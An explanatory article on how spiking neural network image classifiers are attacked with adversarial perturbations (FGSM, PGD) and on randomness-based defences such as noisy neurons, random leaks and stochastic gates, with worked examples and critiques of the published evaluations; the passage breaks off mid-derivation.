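# Random gates and noisy neurons as defences for spiking neural networks

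## What is a spiking neural network, and how is it attacked?

A spiking neural network (SNN) is an artificial neural network whose units exchange binary pulses, called spikes, over a series of discrete time steps. At each step a unit either sends a spike or stays silent, roughly as a nerve cell does, whereas an ordinary network passes real numbers between layers. A chip running an SNN can therefore replace most multiplications with additions and skip the silent units. Engineers build SNNs mainly because this saves energy on specialised "neuromorphic" hardware. Most research on their security uses image classification, where the network has to name the object in a small photograph.

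As with other neural networks, an attacker can make an SNN misclassify an image by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. One family of defences adds randomness, for instance as noise inside the neurons or as switches that drop some of the spikes. Networks with these defences often score better under attack. It is less clear whether they are harder to fool, because the usual attacks follow gradients, and randomness makes gradients noisy whether or not it makes the network safer.

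### The spiking neuron

The standard unit is the leaky integrate-and-fire (LIF) neuron. It keeps a running sum of its input, the membrane potential, and part of that sum leaks away at every step. Ding, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Stable Spiking Neural Networks*, describe the neuron with three equations, which in slightly simplified notation are:

Integrate: V(t) = λ · U(t − 1) + Σⱼ wⱼ sⱼ(t)

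Fire: S(t) = 1 if V(t) ≥ θ, otherwise 0

Reset: U(t) = V(t) · (1 − S(t))

In the first equation, the neuron takes the potential left over from the previous step, U(t − 1), shrinks it by the decay factor λ, and adds the incoming spikes sⱼ, each multiplied by the weight wⱼ of its connection. The result, V(t), is the membrane potential before firing. If it reaches the threshold θ, the neuron sends a spike, and the third equation resets the potential to zero. Otherwise, the potential carries over to the next step.

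A single neuron is easy to follow by hand. The networks in *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) run for four time steps with a decay factor of 0.5 and a threshold of 1. Suppose a neuron with these settings starts at zero and receives a weighted input of 0.60 (an invented value) at every step.

| Step | Left over after decay | Input | Potential V | Spike | Potential after reset |
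|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 1.05 | 1 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |

The neuron fires once, at step 3. If the input is lowered to 0.53, the potential rises from 0.53 to 0.80, 0.93 and then 0.99, which is still below the threshold, so the neuron doesn't fire. With an input of 0.67, it fires twice, at steps 2 and 4. Shifting the input by 0.07 therefore either silences the neuron or doubles its output, depending on the direction, and the next layer receives only the spikes.

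Ding, Pan and colleagues give a formula for how such a shift builds up. Until the neuron first fires, a constant change J in its input moves the potential at step t by J · (1 − λᵗ)/(1 − λ), where λ is the decay factor. With λ = 0.5, the shift reaches 1.875 J by step 4 and never exceeds 2 J. Without a leak, it would grow by J at every step. The leak therefore limits the damage from a steady disturbance, which is one reason researchers have looked to it as a defence.

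Details of the model vary between papers. In *Rate Gradient Approximation Attack Threats Deep Spiking Neural Networks* (2023), Bu, Ding and colleagues also consider a "soft" reset, which subtracts the threshold from the potential instead of setting it to zero. In the example above, a soft reset would leave 0.05 after the spike at step 3. They call a neuron without a leak, where λ is 1, an integrate-and-fire neuron.

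### Why the gradient needs a stand-in

Networks learn by gradient descent. A loss function measures how wrong the output is, and training software calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the loss, then adjusts the weights to reduce it. In an SNN this calculation fails at the spike, because a neuron's spike count changes in steps. The neuron in the worked example sends no spikes for any input below about 0.53, one spike from there to about 0.67, two from there up to 1, and four from 1 onwards. Between steps, a tiny change in the input doesn't change the spike count, so the derivative is zero, and at the edge of a step the derivative does not exist. Gradient descent multiplies by this derivative at every neuron, so when it is zero the weights don't change and the network can't learn.

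The usual remedy is a surrogate gradient. The network still computes with real, binary spikes in the forward direction. When the software goes backwards through the network to compute the gradient, it pretends that the spike function was smooth near the threshold. Rectangular, triangular and exponential curves are all in use. The triangular version that Xu, Ma and colleagues, in *FEEL-SNN* (2024), use is

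∂S/∂V ≈ max(0, γ − |V − θ|) / γ²

where γ sets how far from the threshold a neuron may be and still pass on a gradient. With γ = 1 the worked neuron gets slopes of 0.60, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.60 at its four steps, largest where its potential was closest to the threshold. The training software multiplies these slopes into the chain rule and adds up the contributions of all time steps, a procedure called backpropagation through time.

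An attacker can use the same chain rule to work back from the loss to the pixels instead of the weights, which gives the direction in which to change each pixel to make the answer worse. The attacker can also use a different surrogate from the defender's. *Attacking the Spike* (2022) compared seven surrogate functions on networks trained with and without attacked images, changing the surrogate only in the backward pass. Earlier work had found that the choice of surrogate matters little for training, but here it greatly affected how well attacks worked, and the worst choice differed between experiments. A low success rate with one surrogate may therefore mean only that the attacker chose a poor surrogate.

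Bu and colleagues randomly shuffled the order of each neuron's spikes and found that accuracy hardly changed. One network trained on CIFAR-10 (a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes) went from 93.06% to 92.21%. Almost all the information was in how often a neuron fired, and very little in when it fired, so their attack, the rate gradient approximation, computes gradients through average firing rates instead of step by step. Against an undefended network, it raised the success rate of a one-step attack from 86.3% to 93.7%. They also varied the decay factor from 0.5 to 1 and found no setting at which LIF networks were safer than a comparable non-spiking network, which counts against the older belief that spiking by itself makes a network robust.

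### Changing the image

A photograph has no time axis, so it has to be turned into a sequence. The most common method is direct coding, which feeds the same image into the first layer at every time step. The network then averages its outputs over the steps to reach a decision. Direct coding is deterministic, and it is convenient for the attacker because one altered image is repeated at every step and its effect builds up in the potentials, as in the formula above. In *Enhancing the Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks with Stochastic Gating Mechanisms* (2024), Ding, Yu and colleagues average the gradients of all the copies to get the gradient for the image.

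The perturbation budget, ε, limits how much the attacker may change an image. Most papers on SNNs apply it to each pixel value separately, so no value may change by more than ε. Pixel values are normally whole numbers from 0 to 255, and authors rescale them to between 0 and 1, so budgets are written as fractions over 255. At the common budget of 8/255, each of a pixel's three colour values may change by at most 8 of its 255 steps, or about 3% of the range.

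The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) spends this budget in a single step. If x is the image, y its correct label and L the loss, the attacked image is

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓ L contains one number for each pixel value. FGSM keeps only the signs of these numbers and moves every pixel value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, no attack within the budget could do better, but it is not linear, so the best direction at the original image may be a poor one a short distance away.

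Projected gradient descent (PGD) corrects for this by taking many smaller steps and computing the gradient afresh each time:

xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₖ, y)))

Here α is the step size, and "clip" returns any value beyond the budget to its limit. Wang, Zhang and colleagues use steps of 0.01 with a budget of 8/255, which is about 0.031. A pixel value that keeps moving in one direction therefore hits its limit on the fourth step. In a seven-step attack, the remaining three steps make corrections, moving a pixel value back if its gradient has changed sign. Auto-PGD, a later variant also used in much of the recent work, adjusts the step size during the attack, so a badly chosen step size is less likely to make a network look safe.

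### What the attacker knows, and how to count

A white-box attacker has the whole network, including its structure, weights and gradients, while a black-box attacker knows only basic facts about it and has to prepare the image on a substitute network or learn from the real network's outputs. White-box attacks should be stronger, and they were in Bu and colleagues' tests, where ordinary surrogate-gradient PGD fooled the undefended network on 99.5% of images in the white-box setting and 86.5% in the black-box one. Randomness complicates the distinction, because even an attacker who knows every weight can't know which random numbers the network will draw next. Attackers typically respond by averaging the gradient over many draws, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT).

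Attack results are reported as either robust accuracy or attack success rate, and one falls as the other rises. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under a given attack. Attack success rate is the share that the attack turns into errors, and Bu and colleagues appear to calculate it only over images that the network classified correctly before the attack. Their network classified 9,306 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and their success rate for FGSM, 86.2777%, corresponds to 8,029 of those. That leaves 1,277 images, a robust accuracy of about 12.8%. Subtracting the success rate from 100% would instead give 13.7%. This gap is larger for networks with poor accuracy on clean images.

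Robust accuracy is always measured against a particular attack. Wang, Zhao and colleagues therefore run several attacks in *Boosting the Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off of SNNs by Robust Temporal Self-Ensemble* (2026), try both surrogate gradients and rate gradients, and judge each network by its lowest accuracy. Even that figure is an upper bound on the network's true robustness, because a better attack could lower it.

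### The undefended network and adversarial training

Without any defence an SNN has almost no resistance. Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained a WideResNet-16 (WRN-16), a convolutional network of 16 layers, on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and attacked it at 8/255:

| Network | Clean images | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended WRN-16 | 93.32% | 14.05% | 0.00% |

One gradient step (FGSM) reduces the network's accuracy to close to 10%, the level of random guessing among ten classes, and seven steps reduce it to zero. Older papers that test a defence only against FGSM therefore give little evidence that it withstands stronger attacks.

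Some undefended SNNs are more robust than this. *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) found that SEW-ResNet, a spiking version of the residual network, resisted attacks about as well without a defence as several published defences did, while another version, Spiking-ResNet, did not. The paper suggests that this is because the gradient reaching SEW-ResNet's input has many zeros and so gives the attacker less information. It also checked the size of the gradients to rule out that they had merely become useless to the attack. Architecture can therefore matter as much as the defence, so a fair comparison of defences uses the same architecture throughout.

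Adversarial training (AT) is the main defence that does not depend on randomness. It attacks each batch of images during training and teaches the network to classify the attacked versions correctly. *SNN-RAT*, by Ding, Bu and colleagues, introduced regularised adversarial training (RAT) in 2022, which adds a penalty on the weights. The penalty limits the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input, so small disturbances are less likely to grow as they pass through the layers. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks Through Conversion* (2023) reports that HIRE-SNN, an earlier form of adversarial training for SNNs, brought only marginal gains on fairly small models. RAT worked on deep networks and became a common baseline.

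AT and RAT both help, but not enough to make a network safe. Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained the same WRN-16 with AT, using two-step PGD at a budget of 2/255, and its accuracy was 21.15% under seven-step PGD and 12.93% under forty-step PGD. With RAT, the figures were 23.90% and 14.18%. Each method lowered accuracy on clean images by only about two points.

Training against larger changes gives more protection but lowers clean accuracy further. When Wang, Zhao and colleagues trained a different network, a 19-layer SEW-ResNet, with the full 8/255, clean accuracy was only 79.04% with AT and 80.24% with RAT. In the worst case over all their attacks, accuracy fell to 26.92% and 31.71%. The AT network, which had no random parts, scored 41.87% under fifty-step PGD but 32.66% under the Square attack, a black-box method that has less information because it uses no gradients. Wang, Zhao and colleagues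 take such results as a sign of gradient obfuscation, in which misleading gradients keep an attack from finding harmful inputs that still exist.

### Where randomness can enter

Ion channels in real neurons open and close at random, and synapses release chemical messengers at random, so the same stimulus does not always produce the same spikes. This variability inspired several of the random defences, including the gates of Ding, Yu and colleagues.

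Designers can add randomness in four main places. At the input, random spikes can replace the repeated image used in direct coding. *Improving Generalization and Robustness in SNNs Through Signed Rate Encoding* (Mukhoty, Alquabeh and Gu, 2025) identifies the resulting noise as a key reason why networks with random input spikes resist attacks better than directly coded ones. Other options include adding noise to the membrane potential and placing random gates between the layers.

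The fourth place to add randomness is the leak. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Random heterogeneous spiking neural network for adversarial defense*, draw a new decay factor for every neuron, by default at every time step. Some papers confuse this with a leak that differs between neurons but is not random. Wang, Zhang and colleagues, for example, describe the leak in FEEL-SNN as random, but Xu and colleagues, who developed FEEL-SNN, learn it by gradient descent like any other weight. Variation alone hardly helped in Wang, Zhao and colleagues' experiment on CIFAR-10. Under a fifty-step Auto-PGD attack, robust accuracy was 26.51% when each neuron learned its own fixed decay factor and 26.44% when all neurons shared one value.

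| Place | What the network draws at random | Method | Work that uses or studies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Spikes, with the pixel value as their probability | Poisson coding, a form of rate coding | Mukhoty and colleagues |
| Membrane potential | Noise added to the potential at each step | Noisy LIF neuron | Wang, Zhang and colleagues |
| Leak | The decay factor of each neuron | RandHet-SNN | Wang, Zhao and colleagues |
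| Gate between layers | Whether a spike passes to the next layer | Stochastic gating (StoG) | Ding, Yu and colleagues |

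## How does noise inside the neuron work as a defence?

A noisy LIF neuron adds a random number to its membrane potential at every time step. The number usually comes from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of zero, so it is as likely to push the potential up as down. The neuron's first equation becomes

V(t) = λ · U(t − 1) + Σⱼ wⱼ sⱼ(t) + ξ(t)

where ξ(t) is the noise, a fresh draw for each neuron at each step. Firing and reset work as before.

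Neuroscientists have studied noisy neurons for decades, mostly one at a time or in small networks. In *Effects of noise on leaky integrate-and-fire neuron models for neuromorphic computing applications*, Thieu and Melnik (2022) simulated one neuron with a noisy input current and a random pause after each spike, to see how irregular its spikes became. In *Exploiting Noise as a Resource for Computation and Learning*, Ma, Yan and Tang (2023) built deep image classifiers from noisy LIF neurons, derived a training rule for them and attacked the classifiers.

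### The threshold becomes a probability

Let V now stand for the potential before the noise. The neuron fires if V + ξ is above the threshold θ, which means that ξ has to be larger than θ − V. Because the bell curve is symmetric around zero, this is exactly as likely as ξ being smaller than V − θ:

P(spike) = P(ξ > θ − V) = P(ξ < V − θ) = F(V − θ)

F is the cumulative distribution function of the noise, so F(a) is the probability that the noise is below a. A neuron exactly at its threshold fires half the time. As the noise shrinks, F approaches a step function and the neuron becomes an ordinary LIF neuron. In software, Ma and colleagues compute F(V − θ) and make the neuron spike with that probability.

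The neuron in the worked example has a threshold of 1 and reaches potentials of 0.60, 0.90 and 1.05 in its first three steps. With the slightly lower input of 0.53, the third potential is only 0.93. The table gives the chance of a spike at each of these potentials, and at 1.50 for comparison. The noise levels come from two published defences. Ma and colleagues used a standard deviation of 0.3 on small photographs, and a later method by Wang, Zhang and colleagues used 0.63.

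| Potential before noise | No noise | Standard deviation 0.3 | Standard deviation 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0% | 9% | 26% |
| 0.90 | 0% | 37% | 44% |
| 0.93 | 0% | 40% | 45% |
| 1.05 | 100% | 57% | 53% |
| 1.50 | 100% | 95% | 79% |

Without noise, lowering the input removes the spike at step 3. With noise of standard deviation 0.3, the same change lowers the chance of that spike from 57% to 40%, and with 0.63, from 53% to 45%. Noise therefore stops a small disturbance from having an all-or-nothing effect on a neuron near its threshold, but it also makes signalling less reliable. At the higher noise level, a neuron with a potential of 0.60 should stay silent but fires about a quarter of the time.

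The disturbance still makes the neuron fire less often on average, and an attack that pushes many neurons in a coordinated way can still shift the network's average output. Noise makes each neuron's response gentler, but experiments are needed to show whether it also makes the whole network harder to fool.

### Noise-driven learning

Ordinary SNNs need a surrogate gradient because the spike function has no useful derivative. In a noisy network, the firing probability is a smooth function of the weights. Ma and colleagues use this smoothness to derive a training rule they call noise-driven learning.

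Noise inside the neuron makes the spikes random, so the loss is random too. Training therefore minimises the expected loss, which is the sum of the losses for every possible spike pattern, each weighted by the pattern's probability. When a weight in a hidden layer changes slightly, the loss for a given pattern of output spikes stays the same, but the probabilities of the patterns change smoothly, so the expected loss has a genuine gradient.

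Nobody can compute that sum directly. A layer of just 100 neurons has 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns at a single time step, or about 10³⁰. The second step is therefore to run the network once, keep the pattern that comes out, and consider one neuron at a time while the others stay as they are. A single neuron has only two states, so its contribution to the gradient is easy to write down:

∂P(spike)/∂w · (loss if the neuron fires − loss if it stays silent)

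Finding the difference in brackets exactly would require running the network again for every neuron. In the third step, Ma and colleagues replace this difference with a linear estimate, ∂L/∂s, which treats the spike s as if it could vary continuously between 0 and 1. This introduces an error in most networks, because the loss is not linear in the spikes.

The last step works out how the weight affects the firing probability. By the chain rule, this is the slope of F multiplied by the effect of the weight on the potential. The slope of a cumulative distribution function is the density of the noise, F′, which for Gaussian noise is the bell curve itself. Together, the steps give

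gradient for w ≈ ∂V/∂w · F′(V − θ) · ∂L/∂s

Ordinary backpropagation through a spiking neuron has the same three factors, except that the middle one is the derivative of the spike function, which the surrogate gradient replaces. With noise, the middle factor is the noise density. This is the true slope of the firing probability, so the spike itself does not have to be treated as smooth. For the worked neuron, noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 gives slopes of 0.55, 1.26 and 1.31 at the first three steps, compared with 0.60, 0.90 and 0.95 for the triangular surrogate. Both slopes are largest where the potential is closest to the threshold.

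The derivation also explains why surrogate gradients work in networks without noise. If the noise is small, a noisy network behaves almost like a deterministic one. Training a deterministic network with a bell-shaped surrogate is therefore in effect noise-driven learning without noise in the forward pass, and choosing the surrogate's width amounts to choosing a noise level.

The noise level can be too low or too high. With almost no noise, the density is close to zero everywhere except right at the threshold, so most neurons receive no learning signal. Too much noise obscures the information in the spikes. Ma and colleagues trained the same networks at different noise levels for 60 passes through the data, and accuracy first rose and then fell as the noise increased. It hardly changed between standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.5.

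An attacker can use the same rule to propagate gradients back to the pixels. These gradients estimate how each pixel affects the expected loss, but they depend on which spikes occurred in that run, so a second run on the same image gives a different estimate.

### The first attacks on noisy networks

For their robustness tests in 2023, Ma and colleagues trained networks with and without noise on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has similar small photographs in a hundred classes. They did not use adversarial training. The noise did little harm to accuracy on clean images. With two time steps on CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy from 91.88% to 93.90% for the CIFARNet architecture and lowered it from 93.18% to 92.87% for ResNet-18.

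They then used two attacks. One was FGSM at increasing strengths. The other, direct optimisation, looks for the change of a fixed total size that raises the loss the most:

maximise L(x + Δx, y), with ‖Δx‖₂ = γ

The size of the change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, so the attack may change a few pixels a lot and the rest hardly at all. It starts with no change and takes 30 steps with Adam, a common optimiser for training networks.

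The noisy networks were more accurate than the deterministic ones under both attacks. Ma and colleagues plot the results as curves and don't list the accuracies, so we can only estimate the size of the gain. The clearest case they describe is FGSM on CIFAR-100, where the deterministic networks lost accuracy rapidly as the attack grew stronger and the noisy ones held up well.

This is weak evidence by current standards. FGSM uses a single gradient, which in a noisy network comes from a single random run. Direct optimisation is a more demanding test, and Adam keeps a running average of recent gradients, which smooths out some of the randomness. But Ma and colleagues don't describe averaging over several runs at each step, so each new gradient probably came from only one random run.

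The comparison may also have been uneven because attacks on SNNs usually take their slopes from the surrogate function used in training. For the deterministic networks, that function was a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 0.71, much wider than the 0.3 of the noisy networks. The choice of surrogate can by itself determine how well an attack works, so some of the gap between the curves may not come from the noise.

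### Guarding the threshold

Noise most affects neurons near the threshold. Threshold Guarding Optimization (TGO), which Wang, Zhang and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, also focuses on these neurons. They argue that these neurons make a network vulnerable because a small disturbance is enough to flip their output, and because the surrogate gradient is largest near the threshold, so they pass on most of the gradient that an attacker follows.

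TGO first tries to have fewer of them. During training, each neuron incurs a penalty at each time step if its potential is too close to the threshold:

penalty = max(0, δ − |V − θ|)

The margin δ sets how close to the threshold a potential can be before it is penalised. With a margin of 0.2 (an invented value), the worked neuron's potentials of 0.60, 0.90 and 1.05 would receive penalties of 0, 0.10 and 0.15. The training software averages the penalties in each layer, adds up these averages, multiplies the total by a weight and adds the result to the usual loss.

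The weight starts at zero and rises along a cosine curve to its maximum at the end of training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that a large fixed weight kept the network from learning early on, while a small one had too little effect. In the trained network, about 40% fewer neurons had potentials near the threshold.

Some neurons stay near their threshold anyway, because the classification depends on them. The noise added to them has a variance of 0.4 (a standard deviation of about 0.63), which is above the range in which Ma and colleagues found accuracy to be stable. Noise of this size is meant to make these neurons less sensitive to a further small push, as in the table of firing probabilities.

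On CIFAR-10, with WRN-16 and a budget of 8/255, the results were as follows:

| Training | Clean images | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 93.32% | 14.05% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Plain + TGO | 88.79% | 51.40% | 11.67% | 1.52% | 0.45% |
| AT | 91.32% | 39.14% | 21.15% | 14.41% | 12.93% |
| AT + TGO | 88.16% | 63.03% | 42.52% | 24.76% | 20.11% |
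| RAT | 91.44% | 42.02% | 23.90% | 16.24% | 14.18% |
| RAT + TGO | 87.33% | 69.16% | 54.59% | 38.07% | 33.13% |

With plain training, TGO seems very effective against FGSM but is almost useless against forty steps of PGD, after which the network correctly classifies 45 of the 10,000 test images.

Combined with RAT, TGO more than doubles accuracy under the forty-step attack but lowers accuracy on clean images by about four points. Accuracy under attack was still falling, dropping by almost five points between 20 and 40 steps, compared with two points for RAT alone. Noisy gradients can slow an attack, so a longer one would probably have lowered accuracy further.

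Results on CIFAR-100 were less consistent. Under forty-step PGD, adding TGO to AT raised the accuracy of WRN-16 from 6.72% to 12.91%, but lowered that of VGG-11, an 11-layer convolutional network, from 7.52% to 6.59%.

To find out which part of the method does the work, Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained VGG-11 on CIFAR-100 with the penalty and the noise switched on separately. The first three columns of figures are for plain training and the last three for RAT:

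| Parts in use | Plain: clean | Plain: FGSM | Plain: PGD-40 | RAT: clean | RAT: FGSM | RAT: PGD-40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 71.4% | 5.9% | 0.0% | 67.8% | 20.9% | 6.9% |
| Penalty | 64.3% | 17.1% | 0.5% | 61.4% | 26.2% | 6.2% |
| Noise | 70.6% | 8.1% | 0.1% | 68.1% | 25.2% | 9.1% |
| Both | 66.9% | 21.5% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 33.8% | 9.3% |

In a network with plain training, noise alone gives essentially no protection against the forty-step attack. It helps a little when added to RAT, raising accuracy under attack from 6.9% to 9.1% without lowering clean accuracy. The 2.2-point gain is about 220 images out of 10,000, and it was measured against an attack that does not average over the noise.

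The penalty improves the FGSM result in both cases, but with RAT it makes the network slightly worse under forty-step PGD and lowers accuracy on clean images by more than six points. This may be because the penalty moves potentials out of the region where the surrogate has a large slope. That weakens the attacker's first gradient, but a smaller surrogate gradient does not guarantee that the real network's output changes less.

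The experiment also doesn't show when the noise helps. A network trained with noisy neurons may learn weights that tolerate disturbances, and it would keep those weights if the noise were switched off afterwards. Or the benefit may come from the random draws during the attack. Training with noise and testing without it would distinguish between these explanations.

### Learned leaks and random leaks

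The leak can also make the membrane potential vary. In FEEL-SNN, the method of Xu and colleagues, the leak varies but is not random, which makes it a useful comparison with noisy neurons. *MPD-SGR* (2025), a paper on another defence for SNNs, accordingly lists FEEL-SNN among studies of structural parameters.

FEEL-SNN has two parts. The first is a filter on the input. Attack noise contains more fine detail than the photographs themselves do, so the filter splits the image into coarse and fine patterns with a Fourier transform and removes more of the fine ones at each time step. The second part gives every neuron its own decay factor for every time step and trains these factors together with the weights:

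λ ← λ − η · ∂L/∂λ, where ∂L/∂λ = ∂L/∂S · ∂S/∂V · U(t − 1)

Here η is the learning rate, and the middle factor is again a surrogate gradient. Xu and colleagues motivate this with a formula that multiplies a disturbance from an earlier step by the decay factors of later steps. Smaller factors therefore make the disturbance fade sooner, but they also make information about the image fade sooner.

On CIFAR-10, under a four-step PGD attack with a budget of 4/255, an ordinary VGG-11 scored 15.59%. The filter raised this to 21.56%, and the filter with learned decay factors reached 30.27% with no loss of accuracy on clean images. Setting all decay factors to zero, so that neurons carry nothing over from one time step to the next, raised accuracy under attack to 63.80% but lowered clean accuracy from 92.64% to 81.76%. The 63.80% is surprisingly high for a model without adversarial training and would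 need confirmation from a longer attack.

FEEL-SNN raised the accuracy of a VGG-11 on CIFAR-100 under seven-step PGD at 8/255 from 0.16% to 2.04% with plain training, and from 8.87% to 12.36% with RAT. These networks ran for eight time steps and those in the TGO tests for four, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, the FEEL-SNN results show that a gain of a few points on top of RAT doesn't require randomness.

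RandHet-SNN, by Wang, Zhao and colleagues, does make the leak random. For each neuron the network draws a Gaussian number g with a variance of 1 and squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1 with the S-shaped sigmoid function:

λ = 1 / (1 + e^(−g))

About two thirds of the decay factors end up between 0.27 and 0.73. The neuron then uses the factor twice:

V(t) = λ · U(t − 1) + (1 − λ) · Σⱼ wⱼ sⱼ(t)

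A higher decay factor keeps more of the old potential and weakens the new input. A random decay factor therefore scales the input by a random amount, whereas a noisy LIF neuron adds noise to the potential. Suppose a neuron starts at zero and receives a weighted input of 1. With a decay factor of 0.27, its potential becomes 0.73, and with a decay factor of 0.73, it becomes 0.27. The threshold in these networks is 0.5, so the neuron fires in the first case but not in the second.

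During adversarial training, Wang, Zhao and colleagues compute each attacked image using one draw of the decay factors, then train the network on that image using another draw. The same mismatch occurs when someone attacks the finished network. When they compared gradients from two draws on the same image, the cosine similarity was mostly around 0.3, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, so an attack computed on one draw only partly matches the gradient of the next.

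With RAT on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the random leak raised accuracy under ten-step PGD from 42.09% to 44.86%. Under AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks that includes Auto-PGD, accuracy rose from 30.36% to 47.76%. This larger gain is suspicious because AutoAttack should be stronger than ten-step PGD. It was stronger by almost twelve points against the network with a fixed leak, but weaker against the one with a random leak. Auto-PGD chooses its step size by checking whether the loss has improved, so random changes in the loss probably make it choose badly. The gain of about three points under PGD is the more cautious estimate.

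Wang, Zhao and colleagues also tried letting the network learn a separate noise variance for each layer. Training pushed the variances towards zero, and the protection weakened. Gradient descent evidently reduces the noise because it interferes with fitting the training data, so the designer has to set the noise level by hand.

### What stays random after training

The methods differ in what they still draw at random when the finished network classifies an image:

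| Method | Random at test time | Draws per image |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy SNN (Ma and colleagues) | Noise on the membrane potential | One per neuron and time step |
| TGO (Wang, Zhang and colleagues) | Noise on the membrane potential | One per neuron and time step |
| FEEL-SNN (Xu and colleagues) | Nothing | None |
| RandHet-SNN (Wang, Zhao and colleagues) | Decay factors | One per neuron and time step |
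| RandHet-SNN, second version | Decay factors, fixed for the whole image | One per neuron |

In TGO, the penalty acts only during training. The noise evidently stays on afterwards, since Wang, Zhang and colleagues cite its randomness as their reason for also testing the method with EOT. Noise that stays on requires a new random number for each neuron at every step, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that TGO adds no computation when the network is in use.

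An attacker who has the weights of FEEL-SNN has exactly the network that will classify the image, so repeating a gradient calculation adds nothing. With the other methods, random numbers make the network that classifies the image slightly different from the one the attacker examined. The attacker still knows every weight and the distribution of the random numbers, and can draw as many versions of the network as time allows, so Wang, Zhao and colleagues go too far when they describe this as turning a white-box attack into a black-box one. They also found that attacked images that had fooled RandHet-SNN tended to fool it under other draws of the decay factors.

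## How do random gates between layers work as a defence?

A random gate acts on a neuron's output and leaves its membrane potential alone. When a neuron fires, the gate either passes the spike to the next layer or blocks it. Ding, Yu and colleagues built a defence from these gates in 2024 and called it stochastic gating (StoG).

The gates imitate the unreliable synapses that connect real nerve cells. The probability that a spike makes a synapse release its chemical messenger ranges from less than 0.1 to nearly 1.0, according to *Learning Principles for Overcoming Non-ideal Factors in Brain* (2026), and depends on the type of synapse and its recent activity.

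Researchers had already used unreliable synapses in artificial networks for purposes other than defence. *Stochastic Synapses Enable Efficient Brain-Inspired Learning Machines* (2015) examined how a network learns when only its synapses are random. *A learning framework for winner-take-all networks with stochastic synapses* (2017) also used transmission failure as the only source of noise, partly because it is easier to measure in the brain than the abstract noise that modellers usually add to neurons.

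### From a channel to a coin toss

Ding, Yu and colleagues start from a channel with two states, open and closed. A closed channel opens at some rate a, and an open one closes at some rate b. Over time, the probability p that the channel is open settles at the value where openings and closings balance:

a · (1 − p) = b · p, so p = a / (a + b)

If the channel opens three times as readily as it closes, it is open 75% of the time. (The paper writes κc for a and κo for b, after the state that the channel is leaving.)

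The network uses only this long-run probability. At every time step, it makes a Bernoulli draw for each neuron, setting the gate g to 1 (open) with probability p and 0 (closed) otherwise. A real channel with slow rates would often stay open or closed for several steps in a row, but each draw of the simplified gate is independent of the previous ones.

The gate multiplies the spike before the weights do, so the first equation of the receiving neuron becomes

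V(t) = λ · U(t − 1) + Σⱼ wⱼ gⱼ(t) sⱼ(t)

Each sending neuron has one gate for all its connections. If that gate is closed, no neuron in the next layer receives the spike. In the brain, the same spike can fail at one synapse and get through at another.

### Five neurons by hand

In this example with invented values, five neurons send their output to one neuron in the next layer. That neuron starts at zero and has a threshold of 1.

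| Sending neuron | Spike | Opening probability | Gate drawn | Weight | Input received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Without gates, the receiving neuron would get 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.2 + 0.4 = 1.1 and fire. In this draw it gets only 0.7 and does not fire. It can reach its threshold only if gates 1, 2 and 5 are all open. The probability of that is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 24%.

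An attacker might change the image so that neuron 3 fires as well. Without gates, the total drops from 1.1 to 0.7, and the receiving neuron, which always fired before, stops firing. With gates, the extra spike matters only when gate 3 is open, which is half the time, and the chance that the receiving neuron fires falls from 24% to 12%.

Random gates reduce the attack's effect in absolute terms, but they also weaken the signal, because they block harmful and useful spikes alike. During training, the weights can grow to make up for the lost input, and larger weights also amplify any part of the attack that gets through.

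Under direct coding, the network receives the attacked image at every step, so neuron 3 may send its extra spike each time. The gate draws afresh at every step, which reduces a steady disturbance but rarely removes it. Over eight steps, about four of the extra spikes get through, and the chance that the gate blocks all eight is only 0.4%.

A gate also can't create a spike, whereas noise on the membrane potential can make a neuron fire when it should be silent. A gate can still raise the receiving neuron's potential by blocking a spike that would have arrived through a negative weight.

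### How the network learns its opening probabilities

A gate causes the same difficulty in training as a spike. After a small change in the opening probability, the gate usually comes out the same as before, so the derivative is zero. Ding, Yu and colleagues get round this with a Gumbel-type reparameterisation, which separates the randomness from the probability. For each gate, the software draws a number u evenly between 0 and 1 and computes

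z = log(p / (1 − p)) + log(u / (1 − u))

The gate opens if z is above zero. This happens exactly when u is larger than 1 − p, so the gate opens with probability p. Once u is fixed, z depends smoothly on p.

In the forward direction, the gate is still fully open or fully closed. For the gradient, the software replaces it with a soft gate:

soft gate = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

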